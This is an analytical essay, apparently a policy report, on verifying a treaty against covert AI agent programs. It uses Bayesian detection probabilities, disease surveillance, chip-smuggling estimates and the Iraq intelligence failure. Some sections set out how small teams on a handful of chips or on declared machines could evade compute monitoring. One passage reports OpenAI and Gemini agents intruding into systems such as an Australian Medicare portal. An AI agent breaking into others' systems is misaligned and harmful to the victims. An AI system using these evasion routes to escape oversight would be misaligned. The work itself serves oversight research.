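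Searchers can do better by concentrating on the places they consider likely, but then d depends on whether they are right. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that a hidden site is in the northern half of a country, and they have enough effort to cover one half three times over. The best plan given those beliefs puts 73% of the effort in the north, and by their own estimate d is 0.82. If the site is actually in the south, d is 0.55. Dividing the effort evenly would give a d of 0.78 wherever the site was.

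*The true detection probability* examines this gap between the detection probability searchers calculate from their own beliefs and the real one. It proves that the real one still approaches 1 as search time goes to infinity, but an inspectorate with a yearly budget has limited time to search. The even division has an advantage that the 0.82 doesn't reflect, because a cheat who learned of the northern plan would build in the south.

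*Proving Freedom*, from New Zealand's Landcare Research, describes a survey for bovine tuberculosis in possums that used wild pigs, among other sources, as detectors. Ten pigs can cover most of a 9,000-hectare area with a better than 50% chance of detecting the disease. The researchers combined the detection probabilities from different animals and devices into one map, which showed where they were least confident that the disease was absent and where to survey next. Inspectors could publish a similar map for a tools-only rule, and a sceptical treaty partner could point to the gaps.

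### Combining several kinds of evidence

Inspectors would usually have a mix of evidence rather than a single survey. It might include some site visits, electricity data, shipping records and perhaps a hotline for informants, each with its own chance of detecting a program. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) presents a method for combining such evidence in the case of animal diseases. Meletis and colleagues call it the current reference method.

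To build a scenario tree, the analyst assumes that the country is infected and draws every route from there to a positive or negative result. Routes may divide by region, type of farm or whether a vet sends in a sample, and each branch gets a probability. *Relative Contribution of Each Component of the French Ante-Mortem Surveillance System* explains, for cattle tuberculosis, that multiplying the probabilities along each route and adding the products for the routes that end in detection gives the system's sensitivity, which is the probability of detection, d.

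The calculation also requires the analyst to assume how common the infection would be if it were present, because no sample can rule out a single infected animal in a whole country. Veterinarians call this assumed level the design prevalence. The resulting d applies to an infection at or above that level.

In *Combining information from surveys of several species*, Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011) applied the method to a fox tapeworm that can kill people. Sweden, Finland and Norway had never found the parasite, and they required owners to deworm dogs and cats before bringing them in. To justify this rule, the countries had to show that they were probably free of it. The researchers collected ten years of results from foxes, raccoon dogs, pigs, wild boar and rodents, and set a design prevalence of 1% for foxes. They started from even odds that each country was infected.

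Swedish inspectors had examined the carcasses of about 88,000 pigs, 207,000 wild boar and just under 3,000 foxes, but the foxes mattered most. For an infected pig to be detected, an inspector had to notice a small lesion in its liver (a chance of about 10%), send a sample to a laboratory (about 20%) and get a correct diagnosis (perhaps 40%), so meat inspection would have caught fewer than one infected pig in a hundred. Infected pigs would also have been very rare. The pigs therefore contributed a yearly d below 0.01, and the wild boar contributed at most 0.03. For foxes, examining 300 animals a year with a test that catches four infections in five gives a d of about 0.91 at a prevalence of 1%. We can therefore infer almost nothing about coverage from the number of observations alone.

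The researchers multiplied the chances of missing the parasite in each species to get d for each year, then applied Bayes' theorem. By December 2009 the probability that Sweden was free of the parasite had reached 99%. When they lowered the design prevalence in foxes from 1% to 0.5%, the Swedish figure fell to 95%, and at 0.05% it fell to 54%. Finland's figure stayed at 98% because its surveys of rodents and raccoon dogs did not depend on the assumption about foxes.

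Sweden first detected the parasite in February 2011, the month the paper came out (*A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method*). The infected fox had been shot on the west coast in 2010. Miller, Olsson and colleagues (2016) report in *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden* that a national survey then examined 2,985 foxes and found three infected, or about 0.1%. At that prevalence, a yearly sample of 300 foxes has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the parasite.

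The 99% figure may have been correct for a parasite present in at least 1% of foxes. Wahlström and colleagues had mentioned that the parasite might already be present at a lower level. But an official who read "99% free" without the 1% design prevalence would have been badly misled.

The infection was also clustered. Miller and colleagues collected 714 samples of fox droppings from places where they expected the parasite to thrive, and 41 were positive. They found the parasite in all four regions they searched, including two where the national survey had found none, but only one to three collection sites in each region had positive samples. At one site, 13 of 25 samples were positive. When violations cluster like this, a formula that treats each animal as an independent draw overstates d, and a search of the likely places can find violations that a much larger general survey misses.

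The European Union still uses a design prevalence of 1%. *Annual assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2026* (Rusinà and Zancanaro, 2026) reports that countries that want to keep special rules for imported dogs must run surveillance every 12 months that could detect the parasite at this prevalence with 95% confidence. Finland, Ireland, Northern Ireland and Norway all met the standard and did not find the parasite. By the rule of three, testing about 300 animals with a perfect test would meet this standard. The same 300 tests would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting a parasite as rare as Sweden's.

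Martin, Cameron and Greiner's method also allows for streams of evidence that are not independent, which matters when they share a blind spot. Suppose a cheat is equally likely to use a new site or a declared data center, and each of three streams would detect a program at a new site with probability 0.8 but could never detect one in a declared center. Each stream then has a d of 0.4. Multiplying the probabilities of a miss as if the streams were independent gives a combined d of 0.78. A tree that first divides by type of site gives 0.50, and adding more streams of the same kind cannot raise it above that.

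### How large a program?

For a covert AI program, the counterpart of design prevalence is the program's size, and inspectors need a separate probability of detection, d, for each size they want to exclude.

In an invented case, an observer puts the probability that a covert program exists at 10%, with 4 percentage points for a large program, 3 for a medium one and 3 for a small one. The search would detect these with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.05 respectively, and it produces no false alarms. If the search finds nothing, only the points it would have missed remain.

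| | Prior | d | Points left after silence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large program | 4% | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.4% |
| Medium program | 3% | 0.4 | 1.80 | 1.9% |
| Small program | 3% | 0.05 | 2.85 | 3.0% |
| No program | 90% | – | 90.00 | 94.7% |

The remaining points add up to 95.05, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The probability of some covert program falls from 10% to 5.3%. The share of that probability from small programs rises from less than a third to over half.

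The average d is about 0.5, but the inspectors have almost excluded a large program and learned almost nothing about a small one. Detecting large programs with certainty would lower the total only to 4.9%, and raising d for medium programs to 0.9 would lower it to 3.8%. Even perfect detection of both large and medium programs would leave 3.1%, so an inspectorate that had promised its partners 1% would need a way to detect small teams.

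Whether inspectors should promise to rule out even a small program depends partly on how much damage one could do. They can't settle this by searching, so they would have to state the size of program to which their confidence applies.

### How silence ages

A country that was clean last year may not be clean now. Martin, Cameron and Greiner's method deals with this by adding the chance of a new start before each new round of evidence. If P is the probability of a program after the last look and r is the chance that one has started since, the new prior is

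P + r − P × r

Suppose that inspectors look once a year with a d of 0.5 and no false alarms, that a country without a program has a 2% chance of starting one each year, and that the initial probability of a program is 10%. If the first look finds nothing, the probability falls to 5.3%. It rises to 7.2% over the next year, and a second look that finds nothing lowers it to 3.7%. If later looks also find nothing, the probability is 2.9% after the third and 2.3% after the fifth. It then levels off into a yearly cycle, rising to 4% before each look and falling to 2.04% after it.

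In general, the level it settles at after each silent look is

r(1 − d) / [d(1 − r)]

The original prior does not appear in this expression, so two governments that began with very different suspicions would reach the same figure if they agreed on r and d and found nothing for long enough. For example, when Wahlström and colleagues lowered the initial probability of infection in Sweden from 50% to 20%, the result for 2000 changed a great deal but the result for 2009 did not change. Their ranges imply a roughly 14% chance each year that the parasite would enter the country and establish itself, so most of the confidence in 2009 came from the latest surveys.

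Better inspections lower the floor. With a d of 0.9 and the same 2% chance of a new start, the probability after each inspection that finds nothing settles at 0.23%. Inspecting twice a year with a d of 0.5 each time would roughly halve the original floor, to 1.0%. Starting from 2.04%, the probability would rise to 11.5% after five years without inspections, higher than the 10% at which it began. An agreement that allowed inspections to lapse during a political dispute would therefore lose the benefit of its earlier inspections within a few years.

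The chance that a new program starts would presumably rise if chips became cheaper or a rival appeared to be cheating, and old results would then lose their value faster. Yearly inspections could also miss a program that starts and finishes between them, unless it leaves lasting traces.

More worryingly, the calculation assumes that every program faces a fresh 50% chance of detection each year. A d of 0.5 could equally mean that the method always finds half of all programs and never finds the other half, for instance because it can't see inside declared data centers. The first year without a detection would still lower the probability of a program from 10% to 5.3%. After that, new undetectable programs could start each year, and further searches couldn't rule them out. After ten years without a detection, the probability would be about 14%, rather than the 2% under the original assumption.

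## What monitoring of AI would see and miss today

No inspectorate has ever searched for a covert agent program, so there is no record of successes and failures from which to calculate d. The closest actual experience comes from American efforts to keep advanced chips out of China. A few researchers have also estimated how much computing power a violator could hide under a treaty that does not yet exist. Both sources are useful for assessing programs that need a great many chips, but they are much less informative about an agent that runs on a handful.

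### Counting chips

AI chips are easier to account for than most contraband because few companies can make them. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence, lists the bottlenecks. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them. Only ASML makes the lithography machines that the factories need, and two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could install cameras in the factories and count components at each stage of production. The researcher expects this to account for effectively all newly made chips, but cautions that China is building its own supply chain.

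Chips that have left the factory are harder to trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling to China by a research group that tracks trends in AI, includes a case that resembles the accounting an inspectorate would do. By November 2025, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Most of the missing 50,000 were a newer, faster model than the H100, so Epoch AI counts them as 111,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. A gap that large would alarm any inspector, but it doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

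Records can also reveal tiny purchases. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, draws on Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. In them, universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. An analyst can therefore notice a purchase far too small to train a large model if the buyer leaves a contract that outsiders can read. For a buyer who leaves none, d might be close to zero. The count of 56 chips doesn't help settle this, because it includes only purchases that C4ADS found.

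### What the smuggling figures measure

Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news reports in 2024 and 2025, and they add up to nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The list also omits any smuggling that nobody noticed. To allow for both problems, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and collects the results. One version starts from the allegations, discounts them for error and scales them up for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the estimated number of gray-market vendors in China by the estimated number of chips per vendor.

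The two versions give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100e. Combined, they give a median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

The result depends heavily on an assumption about what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI's main text gives a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, whereas a footnote gives a median of 24.5% and an interval of 10% to 60%. The estimate draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI considers chip smuggling easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. The medians imply detected smuggling of roughly 130,000 H100e after Epoch AI's discounts. Smugglers would have moved about 160,000 H100e in total if 80% was detected,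 and 1.3 million if only 10% was. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence does not allow a confident choice between those rates.

Other models have produced similar totals. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), an announcement from a Washington think tank, reports an estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 H100e through 2025. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the ChinaTalk analyst extended the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI's model of the gray market uses CNAS's method and most of its figures for vendors and their sales.

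The 25% figure is a share of computing power, which a few big schemes can dominate, so it would be a mistake to use it as the d of a search for one covert program. In Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, Megaspeed and a group of employees at the server maker Supermicro account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100e. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ring smuggles 25,000 chips and 75 small rings smuggle 1,000 each. If the authorities catch only the big ring, they detect 25% of the chips but about 1% of the rings. If they instead catch only 25 small rings, they detect the same share of the chips but about a third of the rings.

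Repeated smuggling is also more likely to be exposed. If each shipment has an independent 5% chance of exposure, a smuggler who makes 20 shipments has a 64% chance of being exposed at least once, and investigators may then uncover the other shipments. A smuggler who stops after one shipment has a 5% chance. A covert program might buy from either kind of smuggler, or use chips that its government owned before the rule existed.

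Conditions would also be different under a treaty. Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so vendors advertise, and the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in 2024. If China had signed a tools-only rule, vendors would presumably hide their sales, which would lower d. But inspectors would have rights inside China that American prosecutors lack, which would raise d. We can't tell from the smuggling data which effect would be larger. The data also don't cover Chinese customers who use chips in foreign data centers, which American rules generally permit.

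### How much could stay hidden under a treaty

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a long scenario meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the chip supply, trace existing chips and move them to data centers that the other side's auditors can inspect. A supplement on covert projects estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins a year before the deal, and that China carries out the diversion and the United States its side of the plan competently.

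*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives the supplement's median as roughly 0.5%. The co-author thinks a covert American project could probably divert a similar amount, though the team studied that case less closely. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the result as tracing 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is just above the top of the interval and three times the median.

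Epoch AI's 660,000 H100e was about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so the whole stock was about 22 million. For a stock of that size, Plan A's interval is 22,000 to about 310,000 H100e, with a median of 110,000. The MIRI researcher, writing about a different proposed treaty, said that nobody knows how many H100e would escape monitoring, then guessed between 10,000 and 500,000. The overlap between the two ranges should add little confidence, because neither is based on observations of a state hiding chips from treaty inspectors.

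| Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At least 56 chips (C4ADS) | Restricted chips in Chinese procurement contracts over six and a half months | Data |
| Nearly 300,000 H100e (Epoch AI) | Chips allegedly diverted or missing through 2025 | Data, mostly unproven allegations |
| 25% (10–80% in the text, 10–60% in a footnote) (Epoch AI) | Share of diverted computing power that comes to light | Assumption, by analogy with tax evasion and fraud |
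| 660,000 H100e (290,000–1.6 million) (Epoch AI) | Computing power smuggled to China through 2025 | Model |
| 0.1–1.4% of world computing power (AI Futures Project) | What China could divert without unambiguous evidence | Model of a hypothetical treaty |
| 10,000–500,000 H100e (MIRI researcher) | Computing power left unmonitored under another hypothetical treaty | Guess |

Plan A also gives a size rather than a probability. It estimates how much a project could divert before the United States had unambiguous evidence, and weaker hints might appear much earlier. An inspectorate that acted on those hints would notice smaller projects but also accuse more innocent countries, because lowering the standard of evidence raises both d and f.

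The MIRI researcher expects the number of hidden chips to shrink over time, since chips fail with use and monitored factories would not replace them. But Plan A's co-author points out that as the world builds more chips, inspectors must account for a larger share of them to rule out a hidden project of a given size. To rule out one with 22,000 H100e, they would have to trace 99.9% of today's 22 million H100e, or 99.99% of a stock ten times as large.

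Plan A can tolerate some leakage because the main danger it guards against is a hidden project building superintelligence first. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid cycle in which AI systems improve AI. The co-author still puts the risk at around 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal or comes so close that the deal's members are forced to respond. A tools-only rule would tolerate less leakage, because a hidden agent breaks it immediately, however far the agent is from superintelligence.

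### Buildings and power

Each H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts of electricity, including its share of the server and the cooling. At that rate, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, the output of a small power station. Five thousand need 7 megawatts, no more than many factories use, and sixteen need about 22 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply.

Power records and satellite images are therefore best suited to the top of this range. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that a state that already had 5,000 AI chips could probably hide a cluster of them, because such clusters do not look particularly distinctive. Some of the newest chips need liquid cooling, which might help inspectors recognize a site, but others may manage with air. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards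 to relying on finding secret data centers. Baker and colleagues similarly treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, and build their scheme around chips partly because electricity has many other uses.

A large training run may not need a single large building. Developers are learning to train one model across distant data centers, and Scher and Thiergart expect this to become practical enough for a determined state. A run that needs 100,000 chips could then take place at 20 sites with 5,000 each. But dividing the work would also give inspectors more chances to find a site. If they had an independent 10% chance of finding each of the 20, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one.

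Inspectors also need to detect smaller programs over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. A survey that reliably found clusters of 5,000 or more chips would have caught the first project and missed the second, though both would have produced equally capable models. A survey with a fixed threshold might still catch whoever was at the frontier, because states with more chips could build better models, but a tools-only rule also forbids less capable agents.

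### Inside a declared data center

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with access to a site could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, because neither requires new technology. The inspectors could then be fairly sure that the declared chips were still there, but they would not know what the chips were doing. Even a visit to look at the equipment may not reveal smuggling. One broker in Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases arranged a $120 million order, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia's staff. The staff came to check that the equipment was properly installed.

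Inspectors could check what the chips are computing by asking the operator to declare every job, rerunning a sample of the jobs on trusted machines and comparing the declared total with readings from sensors such as power meters. An undeclared job would show up as more work than the operator declared. But every measurement has some error. In a data center with 100,000 chips, a 1% margin of error equals 1,000 chips, so a program using 16 would be far too small to stand out. Baker and colleagues think that small-scale uses of a model could fall within the error of such sensors, which is another reason they leave such uses out of their scheme.

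Baker and colleagues see more hope for monitoring small programs in two other approaches. Security features built into chips could record what each chip runs, and network devices could intercept the data that chips exchange. Either might let inspectors confirm that a powerful model stays on known machines and that they know about all its uses. Both approaches still need substantial research, and Baker and colleagues expect that a cheat could get around them until that research succeeds.

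Some methods that would work well against large training runs would hardly help with agents. Scher and Thiergart like the idea of limiting how much data can enter or leave a small group of chips, such as 128. The group could not take part efficiently in a large training run, but it could still run a finished model and send out its answers, which is the kind of work an agent does. The chips perform much the same operations whether a person typed the question or a program sent it as one step in a long plan. To tell the two apart, an inspector would need to see the prompts, the answers or the software that connects them.

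### People and research

Programs that employ many people risk exposure by one of them. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective and can cover almost any kind of violation. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of these methods as unclear, because it depends on the number of accomplices, how loyal they are and how well they can lie in an interview. Baker and colleagues give the same rating to national intelligence agencies, whose findings are also harder for other countries to check.

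These assessments are easier to reconcile when we consider the number of insiders. Suppose that everyone who knows about a program has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. Then d for that year is 0.99 with 500 insiders, 0.39 with 50, and 0.05 with 5. If fear or careful recruitment reduced the individual chance to 0.1%, d would be only 0.39 even with 500 insiders. These chances are invented, and insiders' decisions aren't independent, since colleagues face the same threats and share the same beliefs. Still, a large project would have to keep many more people quiet than a team of five, which might contain no one who wanted to talk.

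Inspectors could also watch the researchers directly. The MIRI researcher cites estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress at the frontier. The researcher guesses that progress in algorithms would fall to about a third of its present rate if the best 500 stopped working on it. Checking on 500 known people is feasible. Auditors could work inside AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The researcher warns that all of this would become harder if AI systems took over much of the research.

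But a covert agent program need not recruit from those 500. By the same estimates, between several million and tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and many of them could presumably connect an existing model to ordinary software. Confirming that every leading scientist was doing permitted work would give inspectors good evidence against a secret effort to advance the frontier, but hardly any against a small team building an agent from parts already available.

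If all AI research were public, outsiders could see much more of what researchers were doing, but a covert project could copy their work. Plan A's co-author estimates that a covert project could use 38% of the progress in AI capabilities if companies published all their training code and algorithms, and 7% if researchers and auditors worked in long-term isolation. Under that isolation, however, the wider world would learn almost nothing about what they were doing.

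### Why agents are harder to exclude than large training runs

Training an advanced model from scratch can produce a signal in several of these streams at once. Someone who uses ordinary software to turn a permitted model into an agent, as Bengio and colleagues describe, skips that training. Scher and Thiergart observe that running a trained model or adjusting it further usually takes much less computing power than its main training did. In 2024, a personal laptop could already run a small model.

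A covert team that wanted a better agent than this simple method provides would have to experiment. The MIRI researcher cites early work on how many chips AI research needs. About two-thirds of the algorithmic innovations it covered came from experiments that used less computing speed than 16 H100s provide, and about two-thirds used fewer than 10²² FLOP in total. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would reach that total in about a week, using Aguirre's figure of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip.

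Those innovations improved AI methods generally, so the figures only indirectly indicate the resources needed to build an agent. The MIRI researcher adds that ideas that work in small experiments often have to be tested again at a large scale. MIRI's proposed treaty would take advantage of this by requiring developers to report any training above 10²² FLOP, along with the code, so that inspectors could look for unapproved techniques. A covert team would then have to stay below the reporting threshold or use chips that inspectors didn't know about.

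Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about how much progress small experiments can produce. One argued that researchers will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware, so regulating giant data centers would not be enough. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That estimate could be consistent with the figures the MIRI researcher cites, because most innovations could be cheap to develop while a few expensive ones account for most of the progress. If so, a small covert team would fall behind the frontier but could keep improving an agent based on a model that someone else had paid to train.

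The lowest figure in the MIRI researcher's range of estimates for hidden computing power, 10,000 H100e, would be enough for 625 teams that each need only 16 chips. To rule out even one such team by accounting for chips, inspectors would have to trace all but about one in every 1.4 million H100e in the world. They would also have to check how people used the traced chips, since the team could work on a declared machine.

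Small programs have limits too. A few chips can run only a few copies of a large model at a time, so a government that wanted thousands of agents working together would need many chips, which inspections and chip accounting could detect. The agents' actions could also reveal a small program. An agent that breaks into someone else's computer, for example, leaves evidence with the victim.

### How long evidence takes to surface

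Evidence of that kind can take months to reach the people who need it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this 12 weeks later, on 10 September. Intrusions that one of Google's Gemini models carried out in May were not publicly confirmed until September. No tools-only rule was in force, so neither company was hiding an illegal agent program. An organization hiding one would have a stronger reason to delay.

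Evidence about chips can also be slow. Epoch AI notes that the US Commerce Department put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to one customer long before prosecutors made their allegations public. In the meantime, only some government officials had a signal. C4ADS examined contracts through mid-January 2026 and published its fact sheet in July. These delays are probably shorter than typical ones, because we know only about cases that have already surfaced, and a recent violation that will take five years to come to light can't yet be among them.

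Delay lowers d especially for recent programs, so the absence of public reports is poor evidence that no program began in the last few months. Suppose public sources eventually expose 60% of programs of a certain kind, with exposure equally likely at any time in the first year. For a program that began a year ago, d is 0.6, and silence lowers a prior of 10% to 4.3%. For one that began three months ago, d is 0.15, and silence lowers the same prior to 8.6%.

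An inspectorate could shorten the wait if it had a right to receive reports promptly. In its proposals on automated AI research, IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress legislate on incident reporting and whistleblower protection. If such a law halved the time to exposure in the example, the same 60% of programs would surface within six months. For the program that began three months ago, d would double to 0.3, and silence would lower the 10% prior to 7.2%, even though the law would not expose any program that would otherwise have remained secret.

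## When silence may be the work of concealment

Most of the calculations so far assume that the kind of program is fixed before the search begins. But a violator who knows how inspectors search can choose the kind they are least likely to find.

In the earlier example, an observer spread a prior of 10% over large, medium and small programs, and silence lowered it to 5.3%, mainly because it almost excluded the large ones. If the violator would always choose the small program, with its d of 0.05, silence from the same inspections lowers the prior only to about 9.5%, because only the inspectors' lowest d matters against such a violator.

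Those searching for covert programs might want to shift effort toward small ones if a violator can choose the program's size. Suppose the shift raises d, the probability of detection, from 0.05 to 0.2 for small programs but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.7 for large ones. If program types are fixed in advance, this is slightly worse, because finding nothing leaves a 5.7% probability that a program exists instead of 5.3%. It is better against a violator who always picks the small program, since the remaining probability is then 8.2% instead of 9.5%.

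But a violator may not want a small program if it can't do what he needs. The numbers in the table below are all invented. A program that stays hidden is worth 100 to him if large, 40 if medium and 10 if small. If inspectors find it, it is worth nothing to him and he incurs a penalty. His expected payoff is (1 − d) × value − d × penalty, where d is the chance that inspectors find the program.

| Penalty | Large (d = 0.9) | Medium (d = 0.4) | Small (d = 0.05) | Best choice |
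|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 24 | 9.5 | Medium |
| 50 | −35 | 4 | 7 | Small |
| 200 | −170 | −56 | −0.5 | No program |

With no penalty, the violator runs a medium program, and silence lowers a prior of 10% to 6.3%. A penalty of 50 makes him choose the small program, which benefits him less but makes silence almost worthless as evidence. Cheating stops being worthwhile for him only when the penalty reaches 190. To interpret silence, an observer therefore needs some idea of what the violator wants, what he fears and what he knows about the inspectors' methods. Inspectors can keep some methods secret so that he underestimates d, but then they can't show a sceptical treaty partner why d is high.

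### Iraq, 2002–2003

American and British intelligence agencies faced this problem before the invasion of Iraq, and investigators later found out what weapons programs Iraq had. UN weapons inspectors left the country in December 1998. American agencies had depended heavily on them and afterwards had no human sources inside Iraq reporting on its weapons programs, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

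In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgment for policymakers. They stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. They put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons, much of it added in the previous year. They also judged that they were seeing only a portion of Iraq's efforts because of its "vigorous denial and deception efforts."

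Inspectors returned that November. The agencies had named the Amiriyah Serum and Vaccine Institute as a plant that could produce biological agents, but inspectors found no evidence of such work there. IAEA inspectors also investigated aluminum tubes that Iraq had been trying to buy. Most American agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. The IAEA found Iraq's account completely consistent with the evidence on the ground.

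Neither result changed many minds. Analysts attributed the finding at Amiriyah to inexperienced inspectors facing Iraqi deception, and the CIA suggested that Iraq was fooling the IAEA about the tubes. In Britain, Lord Butler's review committee later wrote that it was surprised that neither policymakers nor the agencies re-evaluated their intelligence in early 2003, as the generally negative results accumulated (quoted in a news article archived by Global Policy Forum).

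The invasion began in March 2003. In its *Case Study* (2005), a presidential commission under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman compared the estimate with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated the weapons programs after the war. The Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear capability after 1991, no biological stockpiles or mobile biological factories, and no substantial chemical stockpiles. It concluded that the tubes were best explained by Iraq's production of 81-mm rockets. The agencies had got almost nothing right except that Iraq had missiles with longer ranges than the UN allowed.

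The Survey Group also explained why Saddam Hussein kept hindering inspectors and creating confusion about weapons he no longer had. He had destroyed his stockpiles after the 1991 war to get relief from sanctions, but he also wanted to look strong at home and abroad.

### How analysts read the silence

The analysts had good reason to suspect deception, so they could reasonably assume a low d. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program before 1991, had fed American intelligence false information, and knew enough about American satellites to avoid some of their coverage.

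But a low chance of detection, d, only makes silence uninformative. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure of active programs before the inspectors returned. When they found nothing, her confidence should have fallen, whether she had given them a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of finding signs of a real program. It should have dropped to 89% in the first case, 82% in the second and 47% in the third.

According to the Robb-Silberman commission, analysts began to treat the absence of evidence as evidence of Iraq's ability to deceive. This reasoning is partly sound, because silence does make it likelier that any program that exists is well hidden, as with the saboteurs Earl Warren believed were waiting to act. The analysts' mistake was to interpret nearly everything this way. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as rocket tubes Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, yet analysts dismissed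 the rocket explanation as a cover story. The commission concluded that they had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved."

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that analysts and collectors assumed that sources who denied that Iraq had weapons programs were lying or uninformed, and valued those who reported weapons. Anyone who accepts every confirmation and dismisses every denial will become more confident as reports accumulate, whether or not the weapons exist. CIA nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable human source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program, and they had no such source.

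Analysts also misjudged the false-alarm rate. They argued that Iraq would not have used front companies to buy equipment for innocent purposes. But Iraq typically used them for legitimate goods too, because the UN often refused permission, illicit channels were quicker, and opaque deals let officials take a cut. Secret purchasing was therefore nearly as likely without a weapons program as with one.

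Changes in collection caused another error. Satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 through 2002. Analysts who did not know how much coverage had grown mistook the extra images of activity for an increase in activity. Specialized technical sensors produced over 1,000 reports on Iraqi weapons between June 2000 and January 2003, but none gave a definitive sign of a program, and the reports had little influence. Nobody could infer d from the number of reports alone, just as nobody could infer it from the number of pigs that Swedish inspectors examined.

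Silence did affect one group for a while. A senior analyst told the commission that he and other chemical weapons specialists had been drifting towards the view that Iraq didn't have much of a chemical program. Then an informant code-named Curveball, who turned out to be a fabricator, described mobile biological laboratories. The specialists reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too, and they again became more confident that Iraq had a chemical program.

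### How wrong was the reasoning?

The official reviews did not blame the agencies for suspecting that Iraq had weapons. The Robb-Silberman commission considered the suspicion reasonable but said it became a presumption, so analysts began to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought the failure to find unambiguous evidence should have led analysts to question their premise. It found no sign that they had used the methods meant for this, such as "red teams", groups assigned to challenge the prevailing view.

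The political scientist Robert Jervis is more forgiving. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argues that analysts believed Iraq had weapons because this was by far the most plausible explanation of its behavior, and that almost nobody would have found the truth persuasive. Iraqi scientists could not account for missing anthrax partly because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared his anger. Saddam resisted unlimited inspections partly because he thought they would help the United States find and assassinate him. Jervis concludes that better analysts would have expressed much less certainty, but should still have judged that Iraq seemed to be pursuing these weapons and probably had some.

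The 90% example partly supports him, since even a very good search would have left the analyst at 47%. But his defense works better for October 2002 than for March 2003. By March, inspectors had been back for about four months and had visited places the agencies themselves had identified. Analysts should have told their governments that the case had weakened, even if they didn't conclude that Iraq was disarmed, because a president deciding whether to go to war might act differently at 60% confidence than at 90%.

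Jervis also disputes the Senate committee's complaint that many of the agencies' conclusions were not supported by the intelligence. He says direct, unambiguous reports are rare, so analysts have to draw inferences from general knowledge. If intercepted messages about removing all traces of banned weapons had come from Canada, analysts would rightly have interpreted them differently. In his view, the analysts failed to recognize, and so did not explain, how much of their confidence came from their beliefs about Saddam. Someone judging whether a covert AI program exists could avoid this by reporting the prior and the likelihood ratio separately, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion came from the search.

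### What would have made the silence count

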